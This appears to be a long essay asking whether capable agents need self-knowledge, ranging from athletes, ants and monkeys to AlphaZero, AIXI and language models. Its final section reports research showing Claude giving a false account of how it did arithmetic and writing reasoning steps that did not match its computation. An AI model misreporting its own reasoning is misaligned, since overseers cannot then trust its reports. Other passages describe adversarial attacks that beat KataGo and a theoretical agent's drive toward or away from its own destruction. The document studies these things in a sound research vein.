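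Gabriele Wulf, who pioneered research on external focus, argued in a reply to a related paper that Toner and Moran had misunderstood the effect. In *On the importance of critical thinking*, Toner and Moran (2016) defended their view that elite athletes need to alternate between internal and external focus to keep improving.

Some of their evidence is about competition and other live performance. In a survey of 113 golfers on the European tour, 70% said they used at least one "swing thought", a short cue kept in mind during the stroke. Elite weightlifters have reported deliberately adjusting their movements in competition. Elite freeskiers, who perform acrobatic jumps, watched videos of themselves and described monitoring their rotation speed in mid-air to tell whether they needed to adjust.

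This evidence shows that self-attention is common among experts, but not that it helps them, because it includes no comparison with the same athletes performing without it. It also relies on people's reports of their own thoughts, often given after the event. *Evidence for Skill Level Differences in the Thought Processes of Golfers* (Whitehead, Taylor and Polman, 2016) mentions an earlier study in which golfers' accounts after a round were only 38–41% similar to what they had said aloud while playing.

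Whitehead and colleagues therefore asked golfers to think aloud on a real course. Six skilled golfers mentioned a plan on 82% of their longer shots and 59% of their putts, while six less skilled golfers did so on 52% and 19%. The skilled golfers also talked more often about the wind, the ground and which club to use. In a second study, of eight highly skilled and eight moderately skilled golfers, the highly skilled group talked more about technique in a competition for prizes than in practice, as Masters's theory predicts. But the golfers in the first study did not speak while hitting the ball, so their reports are evidence about preparation and only weak evidence about what an expert thinks during a swing.

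### During the stroke and between strokes

Most of the evidence that self-attention does harm concerns the moment of execution, while the best evidence that experts use it concerns practice and planning, so both could be right. A golfer can spend the winter studying a fault in their swing, choose a club by considering how far they usually hit the ball, and then think only about the target. The left-foot result suggests how the two fit together, because attention to technique seems to help while a skill is still developing, and an expert who is rebuilding a skill is in the same situation.

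Choosing what to attempt requires knowing one's abilities, and experts can know theirs without knowing how their skills work. In Beilock's football experiment, some of the experienced players said they were worse with their left foot. In practice runs, the experienced players as a group took 7.9 seconds with the left foot and 6.9 with the right. A player who knows this can train the left foot and rely on the right in a match, without needing to think about either while dribbling. Overestimating the left foot would lead to worse decisions, even if the player's dribbling was automatic.

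Other people can supply some of this knowledge when an athlete lacks it. A coach can spot a fault on video, design exercises to correct it and decide which events the athlete should enter. This works less well when the athlete has to decide during the performance. Freeskiers, for example, have to judge for themselves in the air whether they are rotating fast enough to finish the trick.

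## How much do animals need to know about themselves?

In experiments, researchers often ask people what they know about themselves. Animals cannot answer, so researchers look for behaviour that would depend on such knowledge. They may change an animal's body and see whether the animal adjusts, or let it turn down difficult tests and record which ones.

### How a desert ant finds its way home

*Cataglyphis* ants live in North African salt pans that have few landmarks. An ant may wander for up to 1,200 metres looking for food, but once it finds some it walks straight back to its nest. *Path integration in a three-dimensional world* explains that the ant does this by path integration, combining the direction and length of each stretch of the journey into one estimate of where the nest is.

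If an ant walks stretches of length *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, at angles θ₁, θ₂ and so on from due east, its position relative to the nest is

x = d₁ cos θ₁ + d₂ cos θ₂ + …

y = d₁ sin θ₁ + d₂ sin θ₂ + …

and the nest is √(x² + y²) away. After 30 metres east and 40 metres north, for example, the ant is 50 metres from home. Its nervous system only approximates this sum. It gets the angles from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky, and the lengths mainly from its strides. According to *Estimation of homing distance in desert ants*, the ant allows for the length of its strides as well as their number, since stride length varies with speed and load. The estimate even stays accurate when part of the route crosses hills, *Desert ants do not acquire and use a three-dimensional global vector* notes, although the ant then walks farther than the straight-line distance.

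In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested the role of strides by changing the length of ants' legs. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from the nest to a feeder. There, they glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts and cut other ants' legs down to stumps. They then put each ant, carrying food, into a longer channel and recorded where it stopped walking straight and began to search for the nest.

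An ant that takes as many strides home as it took on the way out will cover

distance home = distance out × (new stride length / old stride length)

A normal ant, with a stride of 13 mm, takes about 770 strides to reach the feeder. An ant on stumps has a stride of 8.6 mm, so it covers only 6.6 metres in the same number of strides. The table compares this simple prediction with the median distance at which 25 ants in each group searched.

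| Legs | Average stride | Predicted distance | Search distance just after the change | Search distance on a later trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 13.0 mm | 10.0 m | 10.20 m | – |
| Stilts | 14.8 mm | 11.4 m | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 8.6 mm | 6.6 m | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

Both groups with altered legs made errors in the expected direction, though the ants on stilts overshot by more than this calculation predicts. The researchers could explain most of the excess by assuming that these ants walked unusually fast and so took longer strides, but the ones they timed walked slightly slower than normal. A 2007 follow-up compared ants at the same stride frequency and found better agreement.

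On later trips, the ants walked both ways on their altered legs, and the error almost disappeared. An ant therefore doesn't need to know how long its legs are, because any constant error in its estimate of stride length affects both journeys equally and cancels out. The method only requires that its legs stay the same length for the whole trip, which they nearly always do in nature. The ants evidently either could not check whether their legs had changed or did not do so.

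### Hidden food, and a wasp that repeats itself

An animal that hides food has to keep track of its own past actions for much longer than a single trip. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson found that scrub jays remember what they hid, where and when. The jays preferred worms to peanuts but had learned that worms go bad, so they looked for worms after a short wait and for peanuts after a long one. Clayton and Dickinson called this memory only "episodic-like", because the birds could have remembered facts about the food, the place and the time without recalling hiding the food as an event in their own lives.

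Hampton, Hampstead and Murray (2005), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) demonstrate robust memory for what and where*, adapted the memory test that jays pass for rhesus monkeys. The monkeys remembered the kind of food and its location but not the time. Rhesus monkeys also provide some of the best evidence that animals can monitor their own memories, so an animal may monitor its memory well and still fail this test.

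A much-repeated story about a digger wasp seems to describe a more extreme case of skill without understanding. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to drag the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while the wasp is inside, the wasp returns it to the threshold and inspects the burrow again. In the popular version, the wasp did this forty times and would never have stopped. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish", after the wasp's genus, *Sphex*, for such mindless behaviour.

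*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre also described wasps of the same species in another colony that, after a few trials, dragged the cricket straight in. George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the experiment with an American wasp, which broke the routine after four to seven repetitions. The popular version appears to come from a 1931 book that mentions the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph, but later writers left that result out.

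In the largest study Keijzer describes, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps in 1985, moving each one's prey up to 15 times. Twelve repeated the inspection every time, ten broke the routine, five gave up looking for their prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Repeating the inspection may also be useful: some wasps use the visit to turn around, and Brockmann thought it helped prevent prey from getting stuck in the burrow.

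The twelve persistent wasps are still evidence that a complicated routine can work well in ordinary conditions and badly when someone interferes. But breaking the routine isn't evidence of self-knowledge, because repetition might weaken the urge to inspect without the wasp registering that it had been repeating itself.

### Recognising oneself in a mirror

The best-known test of self-knowledge in animals uses a mirror. The psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced it in 1970 with chimpanzees. An experimenter puts a mark on a part of the body that the animal can see only in a mirror, and the animal passes if it uses its reflection to find and touch the mark.

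In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported that three of four cleaner wrasse, small fish that eat parasites off other fish, scraped their throats after seeing a brown mark there in a mirror. Critics, including Gallup, objected that the mark looked like a parasite, so the fish might have been responding to that rather than recognising themselves. In a 2022 follow-up, all 14 new fish scraped at a brown mark, but only when they had a mirror. Blue and green marks had no effect, which fits the view that the fish took the brown mark for a parasite. But the fish did not scrape when they saw another marked fish, which makes the scraping harder to explain as a general reaction to seeing a parasite.

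Even a clear pass on the mirror test would be evidence only that the animal connects a reflection with its own body. An ant can navigate without making that connection, and an animal that can make it may not know which tasks it is about to fail.

### Turning down a test

Opt-out tests examine whether animals know what they can do. The animal can take a test for a good reward or decline it for a smaller but certain one, though on some trials it must take the test. If it can tell when it is likely to fail, it should decline more of the hard tests and do better on the tests it chooses than on those it is forced to take.

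Suppose that an animal has forgotten the answer on a fraction *f* of trials. It is right with probability *a* when it remembers and *c* when it guesses. Its accuracy on forced tests is

(1 − f)a + fc

If an animal declines exactly the trials on which it has forgotten the answer, its accuracy on chosen tests is *a*, its accuracy when it remembers. For example, suppose it remembers with accuracy *a* = 0.9, has forgotten on a fraction *f* = 0.4 of trials, and guesses among four possible answers when it has forgotten (*c* = 0.25). It would then score 64% on forced tests and 90% on chosen ones. An animal that declined at random would score the same on both.

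In 2001 Robert Hampton gave rhesus monkeys a memory test that they could decline. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then chose whether to try to pick the same picture out of four. A correct answer earned a peanut, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining earned a less desirable food. Monkeys were more accurate when they had chosen the test, especially after long delays. *Play It Again* (Foote, 2010) describes a further experiment in which Hampton sometimes showed no picture, so there was nothing to remember. The monkeys declined these tests more often from the first session, before they could have learned much about the rewards in such trials.

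Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal adapted the method for rats in 2007. The rats heard a noise lasting from 2 to 8 seconds and had to classify it as short or long. Durations near the dividing line, such as 3.62 and 4.42 seconds, were the hardest. A correct answer earned six food pellets, a wrong answer earned none, and declining to answer earned three. On the hardest durations, rats were right about 75% of the time when they chose to answer and just under 50% when they could not decline. Putanumonit's blog post *Metacognition in the rat (n.)* (2022) points out that these results come from only three rats, and that five others gave no evidence of metacognition (monitoring one's own mental processes).

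### Does the animal know that it doesn't know?

Crystal no longer thinks the rat experiment is good evidence. Crystal (2019), in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, credits a 2008 model by J. David Smith and colleagues with changing his mind. In the model, each possible response has a strength, and the animal makes whichever response is strongest:

1. The noise leaves an impression of its length, which varies from trial to trial. Call it *m*, from 0 for clearly short to 1 for clearly long.
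2. The tendency to answer "short" is strongest at 0 and fades as *m* rises. The tendency to answer "long" does the reverse.
3. The tendency to decline is weak but constant, because declining always earns food.

For example, the strengths could be e^(−4m) for "short", e^(−4(1 − m)) for "long" and 0.2 for declining. When *m* is 0.1, "short" is strongest, at 0.67. When *m* is 0.5, both answers have a strength of 0.14, so the animal declines. With these values, it declines whenever *m* is between about 0.4 and 0.6, which happens most often with noises of middling length. On forced trials, it has to answer even when the impression is near the middle, so its accuracy falls. The model therefore reproduces both of Foote and Crystal's findings without any step in which the animal assesses itself.

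The same approach can reproduce Hampton's results if a fading memory replaces the two curves. If there was no picture, the memory has no strength, so declining is immediately the strongest response. A separate model by Mike Le Pelley, based on standard principles of associative learning, also reproduces data from both experiments.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers and a colleague, Williams, raise a different objection. According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, they argue that animals monitor feelings such as uncertainty and effort, not their own thoughts or memories as such. On this view, the monkey is responding to something in its own mind, but it need not think that it has forgotten the picture.

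Defenders of animal metacognition reply that monkeys succeed in many different tests, and that a model built to fit one may not explain the rest. Hampton (2019) argues that monkeys avoid tests when they forget, look for information when they lack it and gamble sensibly on their answers, and that some of this seems to depend on introspection. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes an experiment by Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace in which monkeys placed a bet after answering and bet high more often when they had been right. Monkeys can also judge more complicated memories. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018) showed them five pictures in a row and asked which of two had come first. The monkeys made more mistakes about pictures that had appeared close together, and avoided more of those tests.

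Crystal argues that a new test counts as evidence of metacognition only if the simpler models cannot reproduce its results. Foote designed such a test, in which rats could choose to hear a difficult noise again before answering. If rats choose a repeat because they are unsure, they should do worse after chosen repeats than after compulsory ones, which include trials on which they were already sure. Foote found this pattern, but she and Crystal judged in their 2012 paper that the data as a whole did not support metacognition in rats.

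The evidence is therefore better for monkeys than for rats, and still disputed for both. This dispute matters less for competence than it might seem. In the simple model of Hampton's experiment, a monkey still declines the test when its memory is weak and takes it when its memory is strong. If that model is right, an animal needs no beliefs about itself to avoid tests it would fail.

### What an animal gains by tracking its uncertainty

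An animal does better to take a test when its chance of success multiplied by the reward exceeds the sure reward for declining. The same calculation applies to an AI agent that can turn down a task. In Hampton's experiment, a monkey that had forgotten the picture had a one-in-four chance of a peanut, so declining was worthwhile if it valued the food it got for declining at more than a quarter of a peanut. A rat that knew nothing about the noise could guess and earn an average of three pellets, the same as it got for declining. Knowing perfectly how uncertain it was would not have earned it more food on average, although it might have reduced the risk of getting nothing.

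Monitoring is more useful when an animal can do something about its ignorance. *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information* (Yuki, Sakurai and Yanagihara, 2023) describes a task in which rats had to leave one side of a box at the right moment. The rats could not time this reliably, and looked back to check when they lacked the information they needed. However, *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking* (Iwasaki and Taniuchi, 2023) reports a pilot study in which four rats did not gather extra information for a later memory test. Great apes can sometimes work out which missing piece of information is making them uncertain, and then find a way to get it.

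Desert ants also behave in ways that suit their uncertainty. Small errors add up over a long trip, and *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants* links this growing error to changes in how ants search for the nest. A rule that ties the search pattern to the distance travelled would be enough to produce these changes, and it would work well as long as the ant measured distance correctly. In the leg-length experiments, the ants on stumps began searching more than 4 metres short of where the nest should have been. Yet they searched a narrower stretch of the channel than normal ants did, perhaps because they also measured the search in strides.

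## Can a system plan well with no representation of itself?

A desert ant can walk home, and a rat can decline a hard test, without planning, that is, without working out what different actions would lead to and choosing between them. Planning might require more self-knowledge, because a planner's own later actions are part of the future it has to work out. Game-playing programs are a good test of this because they plan extremely well and their designers have published lists of everything that goes into them.

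### How AlphaZero and MuZero choose a move

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone, without studying human games. A neural network evaluates each position *s*:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here *p* gives a probability for every possible move, and *v* predicts the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. AlphaZero then searches ahead by running many simulations, 800 per move during training:

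1. Start from the current position, pick a promising move, then a promising reply, and so on, until the simulation reaches a position that the search has not yet examined.
2. Run the network on that position to get *p* and *v*.
3. Carry *v* back along the path and update the average value of each move on it.
4. After the last simulation, play the move that the search has tried most often.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the formula for "promising" in a later program, MuZero, which searches in a similar way. At each position, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of

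Q + P × [√N(total) / (1 + N)] × [c₁ + ln((N(total) + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

*Q* is the move's average value so far, *P* is the probability the network gave it, *N* is how often the search has tried it, and *N*(total) is the number of tries for all moves from that position. The constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ are 1.25 and 19,652, so the last bracket stays close to 1.25 unless the search is very large. Suppose there are two legal moves. The search has tried the first 80 times, and it has a value of 0.6 and a probability of 0.6. The search has tried the second 20 times, and it has a value of 0.5 and a probability of 0.4. The first scores 0.69 and the second scores 0.74, so the next simulation tries the less-tried second move, although its average value is lower.

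AlphaZero learns by playing both sides of millions of games. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights, where *z* is the actual result and π is the share of simulations that the search gave each move. This makes *v* a better prediction of the result and brings *p* closer to the conclusions of the search, so that the next search starts from better guesses. After nine hours of training at chess, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a world-champion program. It won 28 and lost none, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

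AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out where each move leads, while MuZero learns a substitute for the rules. One part of its network turns its observations into a set of numbers, another predicts how an action would change those numbers and what reward would follow, and a third produces *p* and *v*. The numbers don't have to describe the board, as long as the predictions are accurate. MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero at Go and set a new record across 57 Atari video games.

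### What goes into the network

For Go, AlphaZero's network receives 17 grids. Sixteen show the two players' stones in the last eight positions, and one shows which colour is to play. Chess takes 119 grids because the rules also depend on castling rights, repeated positions and the number of moves without progress. For Atari games, MuZero receives the last 32 images and its last 32 actions. The input includes the actions because, unlike a move on a board, an action in these games may have no visible effect.

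Those lists are complete, and they contain nothing about the program's network, its hardware, the company that built it, or whether a game is for training or part of a public match. They also include no clock. For the match with Stockfish, Silver and colleagues allowed one minute per move, so the program did not have to decide how to divide its time between moves.

The grid for colour comes closest to self-locating information. It indicates whose turn it is, but the network plays both sides in training, so the grid identifies a side of the board, not a particular program. AlphaZero and MuZero therefore became superhuman planners without any knowledge of which system they were, what their overseers wanted or how power works outside the game.

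### Predicting one's own moves

These programs seem to have some representation of themselves. Their search simulates moves that they may later make. MuZero's network is also trained to predict, up to five steps ahead, which moves its own search will favour. This seems to be a self-model, if a self-model is an internal representation of oneself used to predict or guide one's own behaviour.

The value *v* represents the program too. AlphaZero learns it from games against itself, so it estimates how well a player of AlphaZero's strength will do from a position against an equal opponent. This is a limited form of knowledge about its own ability, and AlphaZero used it in match games by resigning when its estimated chance of winning fell below 5%.

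But this self-model contains very little. AlphaZero uses the same network to predict both players' moves, and nothing in it marks one of them as "me". The opponent in training is a copy, but the designers built that into the search, so the program never has to represent it. A planner needs some forecast of its own later choices, but AlphaZero shows that this forecast doesn't require any facts about what the planner is.

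### A planner with a body

Unlike a Go program, a racing drone has to keep track of its own position and speed, and a small error can make it hit a gate. *MonoRace* (2026) describes a drone that beat three human world champions in a knockout competition. It flew at up to 100 km/h using a single camera and a sensor that measures acceleration and rotation. One neural network finds the gates in the image, and the software combines their positions with a model of how the drone flies to estimate where it is and how fast it is moving. A second network, trained in simulation, turns each estimate into motor commands. This network reacts to each estimate and does not search ahead as AlphaZero does, so the drone is a better example of skilled control than of planning.

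The champion-level drone Swift also combined a learned controller with an estimate of its position, according to *Flying through Moving Gates without Full State Estimation* (2024). The drone in *SkyDreamer* (2025) goes further by estimating in flight how its camera is mounted. Unlike the desert ants on stilts, a drone that keeps re-estimating its camera's angle could adjust for a change in its own body.

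A drone may not need an explicit estimate of its own state. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Agile Flight from Pixels without State Estimation*, trained a network to turn images directly into flight commands, and their drone flew through gates at up to 40 km/h. During training, the part of the system that judged the network's actions had access to information that the network lacked. The network might still represent the drone's position in its internal signals. The difference between 40 km/h and the other project's 100 km/h doesn't show how much an explicit estimate helps, since the two projects also differed in other ways.

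The drones therefore need accurate information about their own motion, and some also use facts about their own bodies. None of the designs requires the drone to represent that it is a drone, that it is in a race, or who built it. The drones resemble Carlsmith's robot butler in this respect.

### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

A lack of self-knowledge might do no harm in ordinary games but a great deal against an opponent who looks for weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such opponents to play against KataGo. KataGo was then the strongest publicly available Go program, and it learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. Each adversary repeatedly played a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

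Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely, so the researchers trained another adversary against the patched program. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against an unpatched KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

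The adversary loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer.

KataGo's developers then started a small fraction of its training games from ring positions, which soon protected it against the original adversary. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then attacked newer versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The table gives win rates for attackers trained against each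 defence.

| Defence | Attack | KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions and others, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
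| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder and more resource-intensive, as the 4% suggests, but none removed the weakness. A hybrid network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reduced the ring adversary's average success from 70% to 24%. But it was tested against an existing adversary, and the other defences also did well until someone trained a new one.

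### Missing self-knowledge or missing knowledge of Go?

Most of the evidence suggests that KataGo lacked knowledge of Go. A person can easily teach a beginner to defend against the ring attack, and the lesson is about groups of stones. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research on defences, a KataGo developer explained that ring-shaped groups rarely come up when the program plays itself, so it has too few examples to learn from. What it learns about fights between ordinary groups does not carry over well enough.

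The "gift" attack exploits a rule against repeating an earlier position. KataGo's input marks the moves this rule forbids, but the developer found that in the positions the attack creates, changing the rule did not change the network's predictions. Knowing facts about itself, such as its name or which company made its chips, would not have helped KataGo in either case.

Knowledge of its own abilities might have helped KataGo against the ring attack. In games it lost to the attack, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the end, and often until one move before the capture. If it could have detected that its estimates were poor in such positions, it could have avoided those positions. But it would have to play them to identify which ones it evaluates wrongly, and with enough of that experience it could learn to evaluate them correctly. Separate self-knowledge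 would be more useful where a system can detect that a problem is unfamiliar before it has learned to solve it.

A human professional also remembers previous games. Someone who lost three times to the same trick would become wary of it, whereas the version of KataGo in these experiments starts every game with the same network. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while it is in use, which would let it learn from its previous games without knowing anything about its makers or hardware.

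KataGo also searches as though its opponent would play the way KataGo does. That assumption holds in training but not against an adversary that plays badly on purpose. It may have contributed to the losses, though a better model of the opponent would not by itself have let KataGo detect that its ring was in danger.

### After the game programs

AlphaZero and MuZero are now part of AI history, but Go programs remain very strong. The Korean journalist 강 reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026) that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. But according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin received a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points. He also had five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. In the second game, he won by settling much of the board early, which left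 KataGo less room to catch up.

The most capable systems are now general systems built on language models, and researchers cannot establish what these systems know by reading a list of their inputs. AlphaZero could not have learned that it was an AI system, because its 17 input grids did not contain that fact, whereas a language model's training text contains many facts about AI systems. Go is also an unusually closed task, even compared with a board game such as Diplomacy, in which players negotiate.

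### An ideal agent outside its world

Theorists have asked a more general version of the question: could an ideal planner do well in any environment without representing itself? In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of such a planner, called AIXI. At each step, AIXI sends an action to its environment and receives an observation and a reward. It doesn't know how the environment works, so it considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, given its past actions. It chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

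Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, a)

The sum runs over all of those programs. For each program *q*, ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits, and *R*(*q*, *a*) is the total reward, up to some fixed time, if *q* is the true environment and AIXI takes action *a* and then keeps choosing by the same rule. Shorter programs have more weight, so simple explanations count for more in AIXI's choice. For example, a 10-bit program has eight times the weight of a 13-bit program. Suppose one action earns 1 point under the shorter program and nothing under the longer one, while another earns nothing under the shorter program and 5 points under the longer one. AIXI takes the first action, because the weighted rewards are in the ratio 8 to 5. No real computer can carry out the full calculation, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever produce an answer.

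Every program in the sum is a candidate for the environment. Each takes AIXI's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards, but none includes AIXI itself, whose computation happens outside the environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic" because they are made of different stuff from the world they reason about.

This leads to the anvil problem. Suppose someone builds an approximation of AIXI, and the robot can drop an anvil on the computer that runs it. Dropping the anvil would end its observations and choices. However, the formula assumes that AIXI will keep choosing until the fixed time, and the programs it considers cannot include the computer that makes the choices. One of these programs could predict zero reward after the anvil drops, but it would still assume that AIXI continues to exist, and AIXI could never have seen an example of its own destruction.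 A trainer could teach the robot to avoid anvils by punishing it for approaching them, but this would not protect it from dangers the trainer had not thought of.

A 2016 paper by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter offers a partial reply. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities that AIXI gives to its next observation can add up to less than 1. They argued that the missing part can be interpreted as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying. They also proved that AIXI assigns a higher probability to its survival the longer it survives, and that adding a constant to every reward can switch it from seeking death to single-mindedly avoiding it. On this interpretation, AIXI can assign a probability to its death but has no model of what would cause it, such as damage to a particular computer.

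### Does a good planner need a model of the world?

AIXI assumes a model of the world, in the form of its many programs. Two theorems concern whether successful agents must have one. The older, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970, has the memorable title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator, such as a thermostat, responds to the state of a system in order to control an outcome. Conant and Ashby assumed that the outcome depends only on the state and the response, and that a good regulator makes the outcome *Z* as predictable as possible. They measured this by entropy,

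H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

which is zero when the outcome is always the same. They proved that, among the regulators that achieve the lowest possible entropy, the simplest always gives the same response to the same state.

That is all "model" means in the theorem. A switch that turns on the heating whenever a room is cold would qualify, and so might a fielder's rule for adjusting running speed to angle of gaze. The measure of success is also odd, because a heating system that held a bedroom at exactly 40°C would count as perfect, since the temperature would have zero entropy. The system in the theorem does not include the regulator, so the result has no bearing on whether a regulator must model itself.

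Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved a more informative result in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They consider an agent that can see the whole state of its environment. There are finitely many states, the rules never change, and it is possible to get from any state to any other. The agent can pursue many different goals, including chains of up to *n* smaller goals, and for every one it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can then work out the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to some other state, with an error of at most

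√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

An observer can estimate how often pressing a button opens a door by offering the agent a choice of goals. The agent can aim for the door to open at most *k* times in a long series of presses, or more than *k* times, and its first action reveals which goal it has chosen. The observer raises *k* until the agent switches goals. For a door that opens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the estimate of *P* is within 0.075 when *n* is 101 and within 0.024 when *n* is 1,001. An agent that pursues only immediate goals need not contain this information.

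Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with general, long-range competence must have learned a world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to cases involving randomness and to agents that see only part of the state.

These theorems require a world model but not a self-model. The probabilities that an observer recovers describe what follows from an action in a given state, but not what kind of system chose the action or how. If the state includes the position of a robot's arm, the model has to cover the arm too, but only as one more object that actions can move. The theorems also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out the anvil case because a destroyed agent cannot return to an earlier state.

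### When the agent is part of the world

A self-model becomes part of the world model when the agent's own parts or choices affect what it is trying to predict. The drones are a mild case because their position and speed determine what the camera will see next. An agent that manages the computers it runs on is a stronger case. If it predicts the effects of switching off each machine but leaves out the effect on itself, it will mispredict everything that depends on its later work.

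A different problem arises when an agent's world contains a copy of it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains why AIXI cannot properly model such a world. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a computer could approach from below, getting ever closer but not necessarily with a known margin of error. AIXI's own behaviour is too complex to meet that condition. A world with a second AIXI is therefore not among the possibilities the first one considers, and proofs that assume the true environment is among them no longer apply.

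Recognising a copy can also change what an agent should do. Suppose two agents each decide whether to cooperate. They earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own will always expect to earn more by refusing. If it instead expects the other to match its choice with probability *r*, it expects 3*r* from cooperating and *r* + 5(1 − *r*) from refusing, so cooperating is better when *r* is above 5/7. Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning because neither choice affects the other. If the reasoning is sound, the agent benefits from knowing which program it is and that the other agent runs the same one. AlphaZero could do without this knowledge even though it trained against itself, because in Go one player's gain is the other's loss, so two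 copies can't both gain by cooperating.

Predictors have a similar effect. If a supervisor forecasts what an agent will do before deciding how closely to watch it, the agent can predict that decision only by working out what the supervisor expects it to do.

Several theorists have tried to put AIXI inside its world, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares their proposals. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own behaviour as well as its environment. It predicts its later actions and chooses the best next action given that prediction, a little like the way MuZero's network predicts its own search. Reflective AIXI relies on an imaginary device that answers questions about agents with access to the same device, which lets it consider worlds that contain others like itself. It still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would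 treat a chance to improve itself. In the most extreme proposal, by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, the agent is just a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes its world. A perfect model of that world would include a perfect model of the agent, but the agent is only a small part of the world and has no room to store such a world model.

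## Do capable language models describe themselves accurately?

Unlike a Go program, a language model can fluently answer questions about itself. It can explain how it reached an answer, or predict how it would behave in some situation. Researchers check the explanations by tracing the computation inside the model, and the predictions by measuring what the model does in that situation.

### How a model explains an answer

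Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced how one of its smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), it runs two calculations side by side and then combines them:

1. One path estimates the size of the sum and arrives at roughly 92.
2. Another works out only the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.
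3. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. According to Anthropic, the model learned to explain arithmetic from text that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic internally. Like the ball catchers, it succeeds at the task but gives a false account of its method. The question may have prompted this answer, since people who ask how a model did a sum often want a method they can check.

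Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This can be a better record than an explanation given afterwards, but Anthropic's researchers found that it is not always accurate. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its written steps included the square root of 64, and the researchers found the same step inside the model. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. Given a hint about the answer to a hard problem, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

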